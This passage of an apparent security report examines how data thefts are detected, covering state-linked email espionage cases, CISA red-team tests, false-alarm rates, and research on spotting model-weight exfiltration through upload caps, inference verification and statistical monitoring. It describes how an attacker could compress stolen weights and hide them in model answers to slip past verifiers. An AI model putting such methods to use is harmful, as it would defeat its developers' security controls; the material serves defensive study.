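The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, suffered a longer theft. On 11 February 2025 it learned of unusual interactions between an administrator's account and staff mailboxes. The next day it confirmed that the activity was unauthorised and disabled the account. In April it told Congress that the intruders had read the mail of executives and employees, including highly sensitive information about the financial condition of banks. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had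 alerted the OCC, and that the intruders had been reading the mail of about 100 officials since mid-2023 and had access to more than 150,000 messages.

At both the OCC and the State Department, the signal was an account or application accessing mailboxes in an unusual way. It took about 20 months for anyone to act on it at the OCC, compared with days at the State Department. Administrators sometimes have good reasons to open other people's mailboxes, so the activity at the OCC may have been harder to recognise as theft.

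### Forwarding rules at research institutions

A group with links to China spent more than a year stealing data from American and Canadian research institutions before anyone detected it, Reuters reported (Vicens, 2026, *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S.,Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says*). Google, which calls the group UNC6508, published its findings in June 2026. The victims included government bodies, such as military health institutions and health regulators, as well as universities, clinics and advocacy groups (The Hacker News, 2026). The intruders wanted information about defence intelligence, military strategy in the Indo-Pacific, medical research and artificial intelligence.

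Google reconstructed the attack on one medical research institution. In September 2023 the group broke into a server running REDCap, a web application that researchers use for surveys and databases. Three months later it installed INFINITERED, a malicious program that survived software upgrades and recorded people's usernames and passwords for more than a year. The group then moved to a domain administrator's account, which has wide control over an organisation's computers and users.

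With that control, the intruders used a feature of the victim's own mail system to steal email. Administrators of Google Workspace, Google's email and document service for organisations, can write content compliance rules that act on every message matching a condition. A company might use such a rule to send copies of certain contracts to its lawyers. UNC6508 wrote one that secretly copied messages to a Gmail account it controlled. The rule used nearly 150 search terms, according to The News International's *Google reports, Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for year* (2026). These included the phone numbers and email addresses of people at the targeted organisations, and terms from military strategy, advanced technology and medicine.

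Once the rule was in place, the intruders no longer had to open anyone's mailbox. Google's servers copied messages in transit and sent the copies to the intruders, while the originals reached their recipients as usual. An alarm like the State Department's, which looks for unusual access to mailboxes, would probably not have gone off. Software that monitors the institution's network for large transfers would not have detected the copies either, because they travelled from one Google service to another.

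However, the forwarding rule had to stay in the settings to keep working, so an administrator who reviewed the list of rules could have found it even after logs had expired. UT Austin RSOC's *A hidden hand in the research lab*, advice from a security centre at the University of Texas, recommends auditing such rules because a malicious one can go unnoticed for months. It also recommends logins that resist password theft. These would have made the stolen credentials less useful, but would not have kept the group out of a vulnerable REDCap server.

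The activity that Google observed at the medical research institution lasted about 26 months, until November 2025. The group probably stole email for only part of that time. If it carried out the steps in the order that Google lists them, it added the forwarding rule no earlier than about the end of 2024. In that case, the forwarding lasted at most about eleven months, and for more than a year before it began, an alarm over the compromised server or the stolen passwords could have prevented it.

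Google identified the compromised organisations and notified each of them. It had an unusual advantage because it hosted both the stolen mail and the Gmail account that received the copies. Google would have seen less if the group had forwarded the mail to its own server.

### Poisoned emails and a portal for stolen ones

In July 2026, government cybersecurity agencies warned that Laundry Bear, a group linked to Russia, was sending emails containing an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The exploit can run as soon as someone views the message, even in a preview pane. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Russian hackers can steal government emails without victims clicking a link* that the group had compromised more than ten Western organisations.

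Many organisations train their staff to avoid suspicious links and report them, but that training gives little protection here, because the exploit may already have run by the time a recipient thinks the message looks odd. A recipient who finds the message uninteresting and moves on has no reason to call the security team. Detection then depends on software that recognises the message, or on records of what happened in the mailbox afterwards. The Dutch intelligence services had found the group by investigating the theft of police officers' contact details in September 2024, and had publicly identified it in May 2025.

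The FBI investigated another set of thefts by focusing on the attackers. In October 2026, the FBI and agencies from six other countries published an advisory about Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese cybersecurity company, and hackers connected to it. According to The Hacker News' summary, *FBI Says China-Linked Hackers Ran Portal Giving Third Parties Access* (2026), the hackers stole email from government bodies, police forces, healthcare systems and religious institutions in Southeast Asia. They also targeted American organisations, but the summary does not describe any email theft from them.

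The hackers' methods were fairly ordinary. Their scanner held over 1,300 scripts for finding flaws in websites. They also guessed the passwords of Microsoft 365 and Exchange accounts and used programs built to copy whole mailboxes. Because the hackers used freely available tools, the agencies inferred that they tended to look for more vulnerable targets. In January 2025, the company told the Shanghai Stock Exchange that earlier American accusations had no factual basis.

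The hackers also ran a web application that gave third parties, whom the advisory does not identify, access to the stolen email. Reading the email there would not have touched the victim's network or left an entry in its logs. Only someone who could see the attackers' operations could have seen the application.

The FBI based the advisory on evidence that it recovered and observed during several investigations related to the company. In September 2024 it had already disrupted a network of more than 200,000 hijacked routers, cameras and other devices that the Justice Department said the company controlled. The break-ins go back to at least January 2021, but the advisory does not count the organisations affected or date any theft, so it does not show how long any victim went without noticing.

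### Turla inside the mail server

*Exchange for breakfast*, published in November 2026 by the Slovak security company ESET, describes attackers who built the means of stealing email into the mail server itself. The victims were government organisations in Kazakhstan and Romania that used Microsoft Exchange mail server software. ESET calls the attackers' toolkit Cereal and attributes the attacks with high confidence to Turla, a group active since at least 2004 that researchers widely believe to be part of Russia's Federal Security Service.

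One component, CerealBox, ran inside the Exchange service that processes incoming and outgoing mail. It examined messages as they passed through and set aside copies of those that interested the attackers. In Romania, they configured it to copy mail to and from NATO and the European Union. The original messages still reached their recipients, as they had under UNC6508's forwarding rule, but an administrator could not find Cereal by reading a list of settings.

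The attackers controlled the toolkit through another component, CerealNeuron, which listened for web requests to the mail server. The Hacker News' *Russian Turla Hackers Use New Cereal Malware to Steal Emails* (2026) explains that it used web addresses that looked like regular Exchange traffic. Each command arrived as a small program that the server ran in memory, so little remained on disk. Malware usually contacts an outside server for instructions, and defenders can search for that connection or block it. ESET found no such server because Turla used the victim's own machine instead.

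Although the toolkit was designed for long-term spying, it left enough evidence for ESET to find it. On 28 November 2025, the company found what first looked like separate suspicious components on the server in Kazakhstan. Its researchers recognised that the components belonged together and adjusted the company's security product to detect them, which made the toolkit much easier to catch. About a month after the first find, they discovered the same tools in Romania. ESET dates the compromise there to 23 December, so Turla had probably been running Cereal for days or weeks, unless it had entered earlier by another route.

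Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Russian hackers compromised government email servers to steal NATO, EU correspondence* that ESET could not determine how the attackers got into either server or how much information they obtained. The date of the Kazakh discovery also does not show when the theft there began. ESET's attribution was easier because the attackers also used a tool that others had already publicly linked to Turla.

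### What gave the intruders away

In these six cases, only the State Department clearly noticed the theft first, and it relied on a log that few other victims had. Outside companies found three of the other thefts: Microsoft at the OCC, Google at the research institutions, and ESET in Kazakhstan and Romania. Each company could see part of the victim's systems through a product or service it supplied. Government agencies that had studied the attackers disclosed the remaining two cases, Laundry Bear and the portal.

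An AI company could lose some of this outside help if it keeps its most sensitive data on systems it built itself. Suppliers have less access to such systems, which reduces the risk that their access is abused but also the chance that they notice a theft. The company's messages may still be on a commercial mail service, where the company can benefit from what the provider sees at other customers.

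In at least four of the cases, nobody noticed the break-in when it happened. The State Department and the OCC detected the intruders only when they were already accessing mailboxes. ESET found Turla's tools after the group had installed them, and UNC6508 was active for about two years after its first break-in. These cases favour defences that monitor the data over those that only try to keep intruders out, because monitoring mailboxes can catch a spy who got in by an unknown route. That approach has limits, since Cereal and the forwarding rule both copied mail in transit.

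No obvious blunder exposed any of these thefts, but some of the attackers made the investigators' work easier. Storm-0558 kept trying to use a key after Microsoft had revoked it. An earlier disruption had also forced the group off its better-hidden network and onto one that was easier to identify once the investigation began. UNC6508 sent stolen mail to an account run by the company best placed to investigate it. A more careful attacker could avoid each of these choices, and the same investigations might then have taken longer or found less.

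The share of victims that discovered the theft first, one in six, is not comparable with the 52% in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, because published cases are likely to overstate the role of outsiders. Google and ESET publish what they find, partly to advertise their skill, while a ministry that catches a spy by itself may prefer to tell nobody.

Every case here eventually came to light, so they cannot show how many similar thefts went undetected. The details suggest that others could remain hidden, since Storm-0558's access reached far beyond the customers who had the right log, and ESET could discover Cereal only on servers it could observe. Mascellino (2026), in *Russia-Linked Turla Hijacks Exchange Servers to Spy on NATO Emails*, notes that ESET has published technical signs of the toolkit, so other organisations can search for it. However, ESET published them almost a year after the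 first discovery, and a search can still miss tools that the attackers have removed or rewritten.

| Case | Way in | What the attackers took | How long | Who noticed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558, 2023 | Tokens forged with a stolen Microsoft key | Mail from 22 organisations, including about 60,000 State Department emails | At least six weeks for some mailboxes | State Department | Unusual entries in a premium mailbox log |
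| OCC, 2025 | An administrator's account | Access to more than 150,000 emails | About 20 months | Microsoft | Unusual contact between that account and staff mailboxes |
| UNC6508, 2026 | REDCap servers, then stolen passwords | Mail matching nearly 150 search terms | About 26 months inside one institution | Google | Google's investigation |
| Laundry Bear, 2026 | Emails that run an exploit when viewed | Email from Western organisations | – | Government agencies | Investigation of an earlier theft from the Dutch police |
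| Stolen-email portal, 2026 | Website flaws and guessed passwords | Mailboxes in Southeast Asia | Break-ins since at least January 2021 | FBI and partner agencies | Evidence from investigations of the attackers |
| Turla, 2026 | Unknown | Selected government mail, including exchanges with NATO and the EU | Probably days or weeks in Romania; unknown in Kazakhstan | ESET | Suspicious components on a mail server |

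## Staged attacks that test whether defenders notice

Breach statistics and published cases include only intrusions that somebody noticed. In a staged attack, a red team (specialists who attack an organisation with its leaders' permission) records everything it does and can later compare that record with what the defenders reported. The test produces a result even if nobody noticed anything, so it can help to estimate *d*, the chance that a victim detects a theft.

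Some of the most detailed public evidence comes from CISA, whose red team tests American government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. A few people at each tested organisation, called trusted agents, know about the test, but the security staff do not. When staff report something suspicious, the trusted agents check whether the red team caused it, so the team learns when staff have detected its activity. The team usually tries to stay hidden at first, then deliberately makes itself easier to detect to see what it takes to get a reaction.

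Four CISA reports cover tests at five unnamed organisations. In all five, the testers took over the domain, the central system that manages an organisation's accounts and computers.

| Organisation | Length of test | Other access gained | What defenders noticed while the team was hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, tested in 2022 | Three months | Workstations next to two target systems, but not the systems themselves | Nothing |
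| Federal agency, tested in 2023 | About eight months, including three of joint work | Highly sensitive servers and a partner organisation's machine | Nothing |
| Critical infrastructure, report from 2024 | About three months | Several sensitive systems | Much of the activity on Linux servers, after a warning from CISA |
| Government services, report from 2026 | – | Three sensitive systems and cloud accounts | Nothing |
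| Water utility, report from 2026 | – | Sensitive systems and cloud accounts, from a starting point that trusted agents provided | The first break-in, within 2 to 20 minutes |

### Good at keeping intruders out, poor at noticing them

When CISA (2023) tested an organisation's defences in 2022, the security staff reported none of the test team's activity. The team examined more than three million of the organisation's internet addresses without finding an easy way in, so it sent deceptive emails to staff. Two of the first seven recipients ran the file it sent them. The team then moved between sites and took over the domain. A request for a second login factor kept it out of one of its two target systems, and it ran out of time before trying its plan for the other.

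The team then carried out 13 actions designed to provoke a response. These included scanning the network, locking several administrators out of their accounts, creating a new account with control over the domain and sending 1 gigabyte of mock sensitive data to an outside system. Ten of the 13 actions brought no reaction. In the other three cases, defenders interrupted an attempt to list everything in the domain and examined the machine involved, antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file, and four employees reported simulated ransomware.

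CISA blamed insufficient monitoring. Most servers could send data to the internet without restriction, and nobody monitored the management software that controlled machines across the organisation. The organisation had also kept the same password for over a decade on the account that signs login tickets. The team used this password to forge tickets, much as Storm-0558 forged tokens with Microsoft's old key. The organisation regularly commissioned security tests and acted on the results, which may explain why the team found it harder to get in than to avoid detection.

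### Five months inside a federal agency

CISA's SILENTSHIELD tests imitate a long operation by a hostile state. In 2023, a CISA team spent five months attacking a large federal agency without telling the agency's security staff. It got in through an unpatched web server and also through a phishing email. After reaching its main goals, the team tried to attract attention by using a wider and often cruder set of tools, but the security staff still did not report it. CISA then told them about the test and spent three months helping them work out what they had missed.

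The agency had received several warnings. Its endpoint monitoring had blocked some of the red team's tools, including the file in the first deceptive email, but staff did not always review the alerts daily. System administrators had investigated odd network behaviour for weeks without telling the security staff. The red team saw the administrators searching and reinstalled its software under a different name and address. Defenders also left one kind of outgoing traffic unmonitored because they believed their parent organisation was watching it. The agency kept logs for only 60 to 90 days.

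The defenders relied heavily on signs of attacks they already knew. After finding one of the team's programs, they wrote rules that caught several similar ones, but the rules missed the six other control systems the team was using. The defenders were used to internal red teams with familiar methods, and an attacker with different habits avoided nearly all of their detection rules. A company that keeps hiring the same testers could get good results because its defenders recognize those testers' methods.

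The three months of joint work helped defenders respond faster to known techniques, and new rules based on behaviour uncovered activity they had not known about. This suggests that an organisation can correct some detection failures in months, although the defenders knew by then there was an intruder to find.

### A warning from the testers

Defenders did better in the test that CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes, but with help from CISA. The red team got in through a web shell (a hidden page for running commands on a server) that an earlier security tester had probably left behind. CISA considered the weakness so serious that it told the organisation at once. The defenders then searched and noticed someone using an administrator's key at unusual times and for unusually long periods. Over several weeks they reduced the team's foothold to four machines, then the trusted agents told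 them to stand down so the test could continue.

That success was mostly limited to the Linux servers. On Windows, the defenders missed the theft of credentials for the most powerful accounts. They also had no endpoint monitoring on some older machines, where the team went undetected for months. CISA's warning makes the result hard to interpret, because nobody knows whether the defenders would have started searching without it. The result does show that they could find a skilled intruder once they had a reason to look, as some organisations did when Mandiant published a tool for finding BRICKSTORM.

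### The same methods with opposite results

In August 2026 CISA published two tests it had run at the same time with similar methods. Starks (2026) reported in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated* that the government organisation never responded effectively, while the water utility caught the first break-in almost immediately. Three of the utility's employees had clicked on a malicious link, and its security staff isolated their computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

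At the government organisation, the team read the security staff's email to see whether anyone had noticed the attack. It saw them receive low- and medium-severity alerts about its activity and do nothing. Thousands of false alarms from normal business, many rated more severe, hid the real alerts. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), staff did examine one real alert but dismissed it because they could not identify the server's owner. The organisation had several security centres that could not see each other's tools. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) explains that its analysts also had no written procedure for passing on a problem, so they waited when they were unsure.

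WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) attributes the utility's success to knowing what normal activity looked like and letting defenders act quickly, not to a bigger budget. WaterISAC, a security body for the water industry, has an interest in encouraging its members, but CISA also attributed the difference to people and procedures.

The utility caught the break-in, but it was still vulnerable to an intruder who got past its first defences. Its trusted agents then gave the team access to an ordinary machine so that the test could continue. From there the team took over the domain and gained access to every employee's email. The defenders isolated a machine that the team used to approach the network that controls physical equipment. They also detected unusual activity in the cloud, but only after the team had got in. A real attacker might have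 found another way in that raised no alarm.

Of the five organisations, only the utility noticed the hidden intruder without help. If these five were a random sample, the estimate of *d* would be about 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 72%. Even if *d* were 72%, a company that initially put the chance of theft at 50% should still put it at 22% after detecting nothing, so the absence of detected thefts at an organisation like these is only limited reassurance.

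### What happened when data left

In the 2022 test, nobody reacted to the gigabyte of mock data. At the federal agency, a bug in one of the red team's programs produced 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's tools did not classify it as unusual.

The organisation in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* was better at noticing the attack. When the team first tried to send out a gigabyte of data, a web proxy, which relays traffic between the organisation and the internet, probably blocked it. The team then sent the same data in blocks of 100 megabytes, which got through. Hours later, the organisation blocked the address the team was using and cut off the team's access to the machine. The data had already left, but the defenders had noticed the intruder, so a real theft of this kind might not have gone undetected.

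These amounts are small compared with a leading model's weights. At 8 gigabytes an afternoon, a thief would need 195 afternoons to copy the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3, which would give defenders many chances to notice. But a company's training code could fit into one of the 100-megabyte blocks.

The red team deliberately made some of these transfers conspicuous. Defenders who miss a conspicuous transfer will probably miss a quieter one, but catching the conspicuous one does not show that they would notice a careful thief. The block rates that vendors of attack-simulation software advertise do not show this either. Such software typically replays known techniques, whereas a patient human attacker can study the defences, wait for a suitable moment and change methods after a failure.

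### Why a good detector produces mostly false alarms

In at least three of the five tests, defenders received alerts about the red team but left some unread or dismissed them. *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows that even a very accurate detector can overwhelm careful staff with false alarms, so these failures don't necessarily mean the defenders were careless.

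Axelsson begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Among a million people, 100 have the disease and the test finds 99 of them, but it also wrongly flags about 10,000 healthy people. People tend to overlook how rare the disease is, an error known as the base-rate fallacy.

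Malicious events on a computer network can be much rarer. Suppose a company records 10 million events a day, such as logins and file accesses, and 10 of them are malicious. A detector catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. The chance that a given alarm is real is

(0.99 × 10) / (0.99 × 10 + 0.001 × 9,999,990) ≈ 0.001.

The company gets about 10,000 false alarms a day and 10 real ones. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take more than 800 hours every day, or over 100 full-time analysts.

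Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add one real alarm every ten days. To make half the alarms real, the company would have to reduce wrongly flagged events from one in a thousand to about one in a million. This is why Axelsson calls the false-alarm rate the limiting factor in intrusion detection.

The calculation somewhat overstates the defenders' difficulty, because they need to recognise only one real alarm to start an investigation. If analysts check 100 randomly chosen alarms a day, they have about a 10% chance of picking a real one on the first day. If the intruder causes 10 real alarms every day, the chance that they have picked at least one rises to about 95% after 30 days. But analysts normally start with the most severe alarms, so they may never reach an intruder whose actions receive low ratings. They also have to recognise that an alarm is real, which the government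 organisation's staff failed to do.

University of Texas at Austin's *Intrusion Detection* warns that frequent false alarms can also lead staff to disable or ignore a detection system. In the test described in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, defenders had a suitable alert for new accounts with control over the domain, but it was switched off. CISA does not say that false alarms were the reason. The alert worked after the defenders switched it on and the team repeated the action.

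### How defenders can reduce false alarms

Narrower rules catch fewer attacks but can make each alarm much more useful. With 10 malicious events and 10 million harmless ones a day, a rule that catches half of the malicious events and wrongly flags one harmless event in a million would produce 5 real alarms and 10 false ones, which a single analyst can check. Erbacher argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that defenders should study false alarms as closely as real ones. If a backup program causes thousands of false alarms, for instance, one exception can remove them all.

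Exceptions in monitoring also give attackers places to hide. The federal agency had set its monitoring software to ignore everything in certain folders and had left the list of rules where any user could read it. The red team read the list and put its programs in those folders.

Correlating events means raising an alarm only when several suspicious events occur together. Suppose the 10 million events come equally from 10,000 computers, and each computer has an average of one false alarm a day. If these false alarms occur independently and the company investigates only computers with at least five alarms, it will have about 37 computers to investigate each day instead of 10,000 alarms. If an intruder performs all 10 malicious actions on one computer, that computer will almost certainly be among those investigated.

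The real gain is likely to be smaller. False alarms tend to cluster, because a computer with one unusual program may set off dozens. An intruder can also spread the work across many computers and accounts so that none reaches the threshold. The SILENTSHIELD team used various accounts and at least seven kinds of remote-control program, partly to make its actions harder to connect.

A decoy file avoids the base-rate problem because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to open it. If staff and backup software accidentally touch the company's decoys twice a day and an intruder opens one, a third of that day's alarms are real. The share is this high because the detector now checks a handful of events instead of 10 million, even though it is no more accurate than before.

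The same idea works with accounts. After the 2022 test, CISA suggested creating decoy service accounts (accounts used by programs) to expose anyone trying to crack their passwords. The red team had collected scrambled passwords from 610 service accounts without anyone noticing, and a monitored decoy could have revealed the attempt. A decoy is less likely to catch an employee who already knows where the real files are, or an intruder who takes only one chosen file.

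### What AI could change

An AI model that reads every alarm could reduce the workload without making the rules narrower. If it dismissed 99% of the 10,000 false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones, analysts would have about 109 alarms a day, 9 of them real. Whether a model performs that well depends on the information it receives. Without a record of who owned the server, it might have made the same mistake as the government organisation's staff, and it cannot examine activity that nobody logged. A staged attack could measure both rates, because the red team knows which alarms are real.

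CISA's bulletin *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (1 December 2026) reports numerous American incidents in which AI agents automated parts of an attack. It finds that the agents make intrusions faster and increase the number of targets but do not change the underlying techniques. Existing detection rules may therefore still work, but staff who take days to read an alert will fall further behind.

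### How far the results apply to AI companies

Five organisations are a small and unusual sample. CISA generally tests organisations that ask for it, and these may take security more seriously than most or may already suspect a problem. CISA also decides which results to publish, and Starks notes that public reports on its red team have been rare since the first in 2023. The supply of outside testing may also be shrinking. Geller (2026), in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*, reported that the agency was ending these assessments amid concerns about its workload.

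The tests may also understate what the best attackers can do. They lasted months, closer to an operation in RAND's OC3 class than to a major state operation, which takes a year or more. The 2022 team had a plausible plan for reaching a target when it ran out of time. But the red team could take risks that a spy might avoid, since discovery would not have exposed a government or led to an arrest.

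None of the five is known to be a leading AI company. Such a company can afford more security staff than a water utility, but its researchers constantly run new programs and move large files, so normal activity is harder to define. Servers that hold finished model weights should be easier to monitor, because fewer people and programs need to use them and rules for unusual transfers can be much stricter.

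## Experiments on detecting model weights as they leave a data centre

The weights of a leading model are so large that sending them out takes time, and defenders can use that time to notice the theft. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which takes about 11.6 days to send at one megabyte a second. CISA's red teams moved too little data to test whether this delay helps defenders. Other researchers have since measured how far a thief can shrink the weights before sending them, and tested whether software can recognise a theft in progress.

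### Limits on outgoing data

Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, points out that weights must leave through the data centre's internet connection unless someone carries them out of the building. A company can therefore cap how much data its servers send. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, suggests that the cap might be low enough to keep the weights in even if an attacker fully controlled the servers, while still letting customers receive their answers.

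The time a thief needs is the size of the file divided by the permitted rate:

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 megabyte a second | At 10 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| The same weights after tenfold compression | 100 gigabytes | 28 hours | 116 days |
| An archive of training code | 100 megabytes | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours |
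| A short description of a training method | 1 kilobyte | 0.001 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

A cap that stretches the theft of the weights to three years delays the code by less than three hours.

Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as preliminary and experimental. They restrict traffic out of the computing environments that hold weights, and security systems can block a transfer that uses unusual bandwidth. The company expected to lower the limits over time, until it would be very difficult for a thief to finish before being noticed. It also had to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, which it found useful for detection in general. The accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, mentions more than 100 security controls and singles out the bandwidth limits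 as particularly suited to protecting weights. Neither document gives a figure for the limits, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

A company cannot cap total traffic below what its customers need. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. Together the users receive 3 terabytes a day, almost as much as the 3.6 terabytes the researchers assume for the weights of a model like GPT-4. A cap on total traffic is therefore too loose to protect such a model by itself, so the company also has to check what the traffic contains.

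### How small stolen weights can become

Brown and colleagues consider an attacker who has taken over a server that answers customers' questions and who can read the model weights on it. The attacker cannot physically remove a drive, and the company inspects outgoing traffic, so the attacker has to send the weights out inside answers to accounts they control. Part of a model is worth far less than all of it, so the defender succeeds if it notices the theft before the transfer ends.

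Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work immediately. A thief can compress a model much further and repair the damage later with extra training. The researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, which the paper calls sixteenfold compression, although the ratio is about 14. They then trained it on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used to create it. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. Random weights that received the same training scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing, so the compressed weights must have preserved most of the model's ability.

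A larger model, Qwen2-7B, lost more, scoring 70.5% before compression, 65.5% at 3 bits per parameter and 48.5% at 1.5 bits. The researchers repaired it with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as they used for the smaller model, so the greater loss may come from the shorter repair. They also suggest that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 might shrink 160-fold, because its compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals. They did not fully evaluate that model, so they don't know how well it would have worked.

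These ratios start from 16 bits per parameter, but companies often run models at 8 or 4 bits. Kimi K3 uses about 4.5 bits per parameter, so reducing it to 1.15 bits would make the file about four times smaller, not fourteen.

Brown and colleagues estimate the length of a theft in days as

*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*),

where *M* is the size of the weights in bits and *c* is the fraction that remains after compression. *E* is the number of bits each user receives a day, *N* is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and *s* is the share of their traffic that consists of stolen data. The paper assumes at most 200,000 such accounts and a share of at most one tenth. At those maximum values, the formula gives these times for the 3.6-terabyte model:

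| What the service sends to users | Without compression | After 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The paper's claim that compression cuts a theft from months to days therefore comes from a calculation, not a timed transfer. The calculation also uses stronger compression than the fourteenfold at which the small model kept most of its score. The differences between the rows suggest a simple defence, which is to produce images and video on separate machines so that the servers holding the language model's weights need to send out only text.

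The chance that a theft taking *T* days finishes before anyone notices is (1 − *p*)^*T*, where *p* is the chance of detection per day. Brown and colleagues assume that *p* is 0.1%. Even an uncompressed theft through a service with text and images would then succeed 89% of the time, so compression could add little. If *p* were 1%, the thief's chance would be 31% without compression and 96% with it. How much compression helps a thief depends heavily on *p*, which nobody has measured. The formula also leaves out the computation needed to compress the weights on the victim's own servers, which might attract attention.

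The researchers tested three defences. One trained the model to resist compression, but this made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. Another rearranges the weights at intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together. The researchers could easily undo this for a single layer, but recovering a whole model appeared much harder.

The researchers were most hopeful about the third defence, a watermark that hides a 128-bit label in the weights to record where and when that copy was in use. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, about a thousandth of the amount used to repair the compressed model. They did not test attempts to remove it. The watermark also does not alert the owner during a theft, and it is useful only if the owner later obtains the stolen weights.

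### Replaying answers on a trusted machine

A company can look for theft in progress by checking whether its servers send the answers that the model should have produced. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this. A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, by calculating a probability for each possible next token and using random numbers to choose one. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. If the company records each question, answer and seed, a second machine running the same model should choose the same tokens. An answer that carries stolen data has to differ from those tokens somewhere.

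The second machine, called the verifier, is isolated from the servers that customers use. It takes a random sample of the recorded answers and estimates how likely an honest server would have been to choose each token with that seed. Because the verifier already has the whole answer, it can process all the tokens at once, which is several times more efficient than generating them one by one. The sample can be small, because if 1% of answers carried stolen data, 460 randomly chosen answers would include at least one of them with 99% probability.

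Even honest servers do not always produce identical answers from the same seed. Computers round when they do arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends partly on how many requests a server is handling at once. When two tokens have almost the same score, rounding can change which one the server picks, so the verifier has to accept both.

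This tolerance limits how much can leak unnoticed. If the verifier would accept *n* different tokens at some position, the choice among them can convey at most log₂ *n* bits. With one acceptable token the choice conveys nothing, with two it conveys up to one bit, and with four up to two bits. Without any check, a token could convey about 16 bits, because the model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

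Rinberg and colleagues state three mathematical bounds on the leak. The most general one holds even if the recipient knows the seed, and limits the leak from an answer of *ℓ* tokens to *ℓτ* bits, where *τ* is the average improbability per token, in bits, that the verifier tolerates. The other two assume that the recipient does not know the seed and that positions with several acceptable tokens occur independently. In the experiments, about 2% of positions had more than one plausible token. If each had two, one of these bounds would be just over 0.02 bits per token. The researchers present the other as stricter, but their printed formula gives 0.86 bits for the same values, so it probably contains an error.

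The experiments also measured the worst case directly on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, the verifier left less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity available for a leak. If a company sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The researchers classify thefts as fast, intermediate or slow. A fast theft ends before people can intervene, for example because thousands of servers each leak a small part of the weights. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, so staff have time to respond to an alarm. A slow theft takes months or years, by which time the model may no longer be valuable. A thief has to steal slowly to avoid detection by the verifier, which does not itself block thefts.

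A delay of 200 days exceeds the average lag of open models, so a competitor would gain little from the theft. But this estimate is only valid if the weights cannot be compressed. If a thief could make them ten times smaller, the theft would take 20 days and would no longer count as slow.

The paper's summary puts the share of honest tokens that the verifier wrongly flags at 1%, but its main text puts it at 0.01%. The difference matters because of the base-rate problem that Axelsson described. A terabyte of text contains roughly 250 billion tokens. If the verifier replayed 1% of them, an error rate of 0.01% would produce 250,000 false flags a day, and a rate of 1% would produce 25 million. Rinberg and colleagues leave each company to decide how many flags should trigger an investigation.

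Their bounds also hold only if the attacker cannot alter the verifier or the records, predict which answers the verifier will check, or influence the random numbers. The company has to close every other route out of the server. The verifier needs its own copy of the model, so the company must protect a second set of weights.

### Combining weak evidence from many answers

A company that checks answers indefinitely will eventually get a false alarm if each check has even a small chance of causing one. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) introduces a test that limits the overall chance of a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

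For each answer, the verifier records whether the server sent a different token at a point where the expected one had a clear lead. Rounding rarely causes such a mismatch. The researchers first measure how often it happens while the server is known to be honest, and use a cautious upper estimate, *q*. The evidence of theft starts at 1. After each answer, the monitor multiplies it by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*),

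where *A* is 1 if the answer contained a mismatch and 0 if it did not. The value of *λ* determines how strongly the evidence reacts, and the monitor has to fix it before it checks the answer.

On an honest server, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, then guarantees that

P(evidence ever reaches 1/*α*) ≤ *α*.

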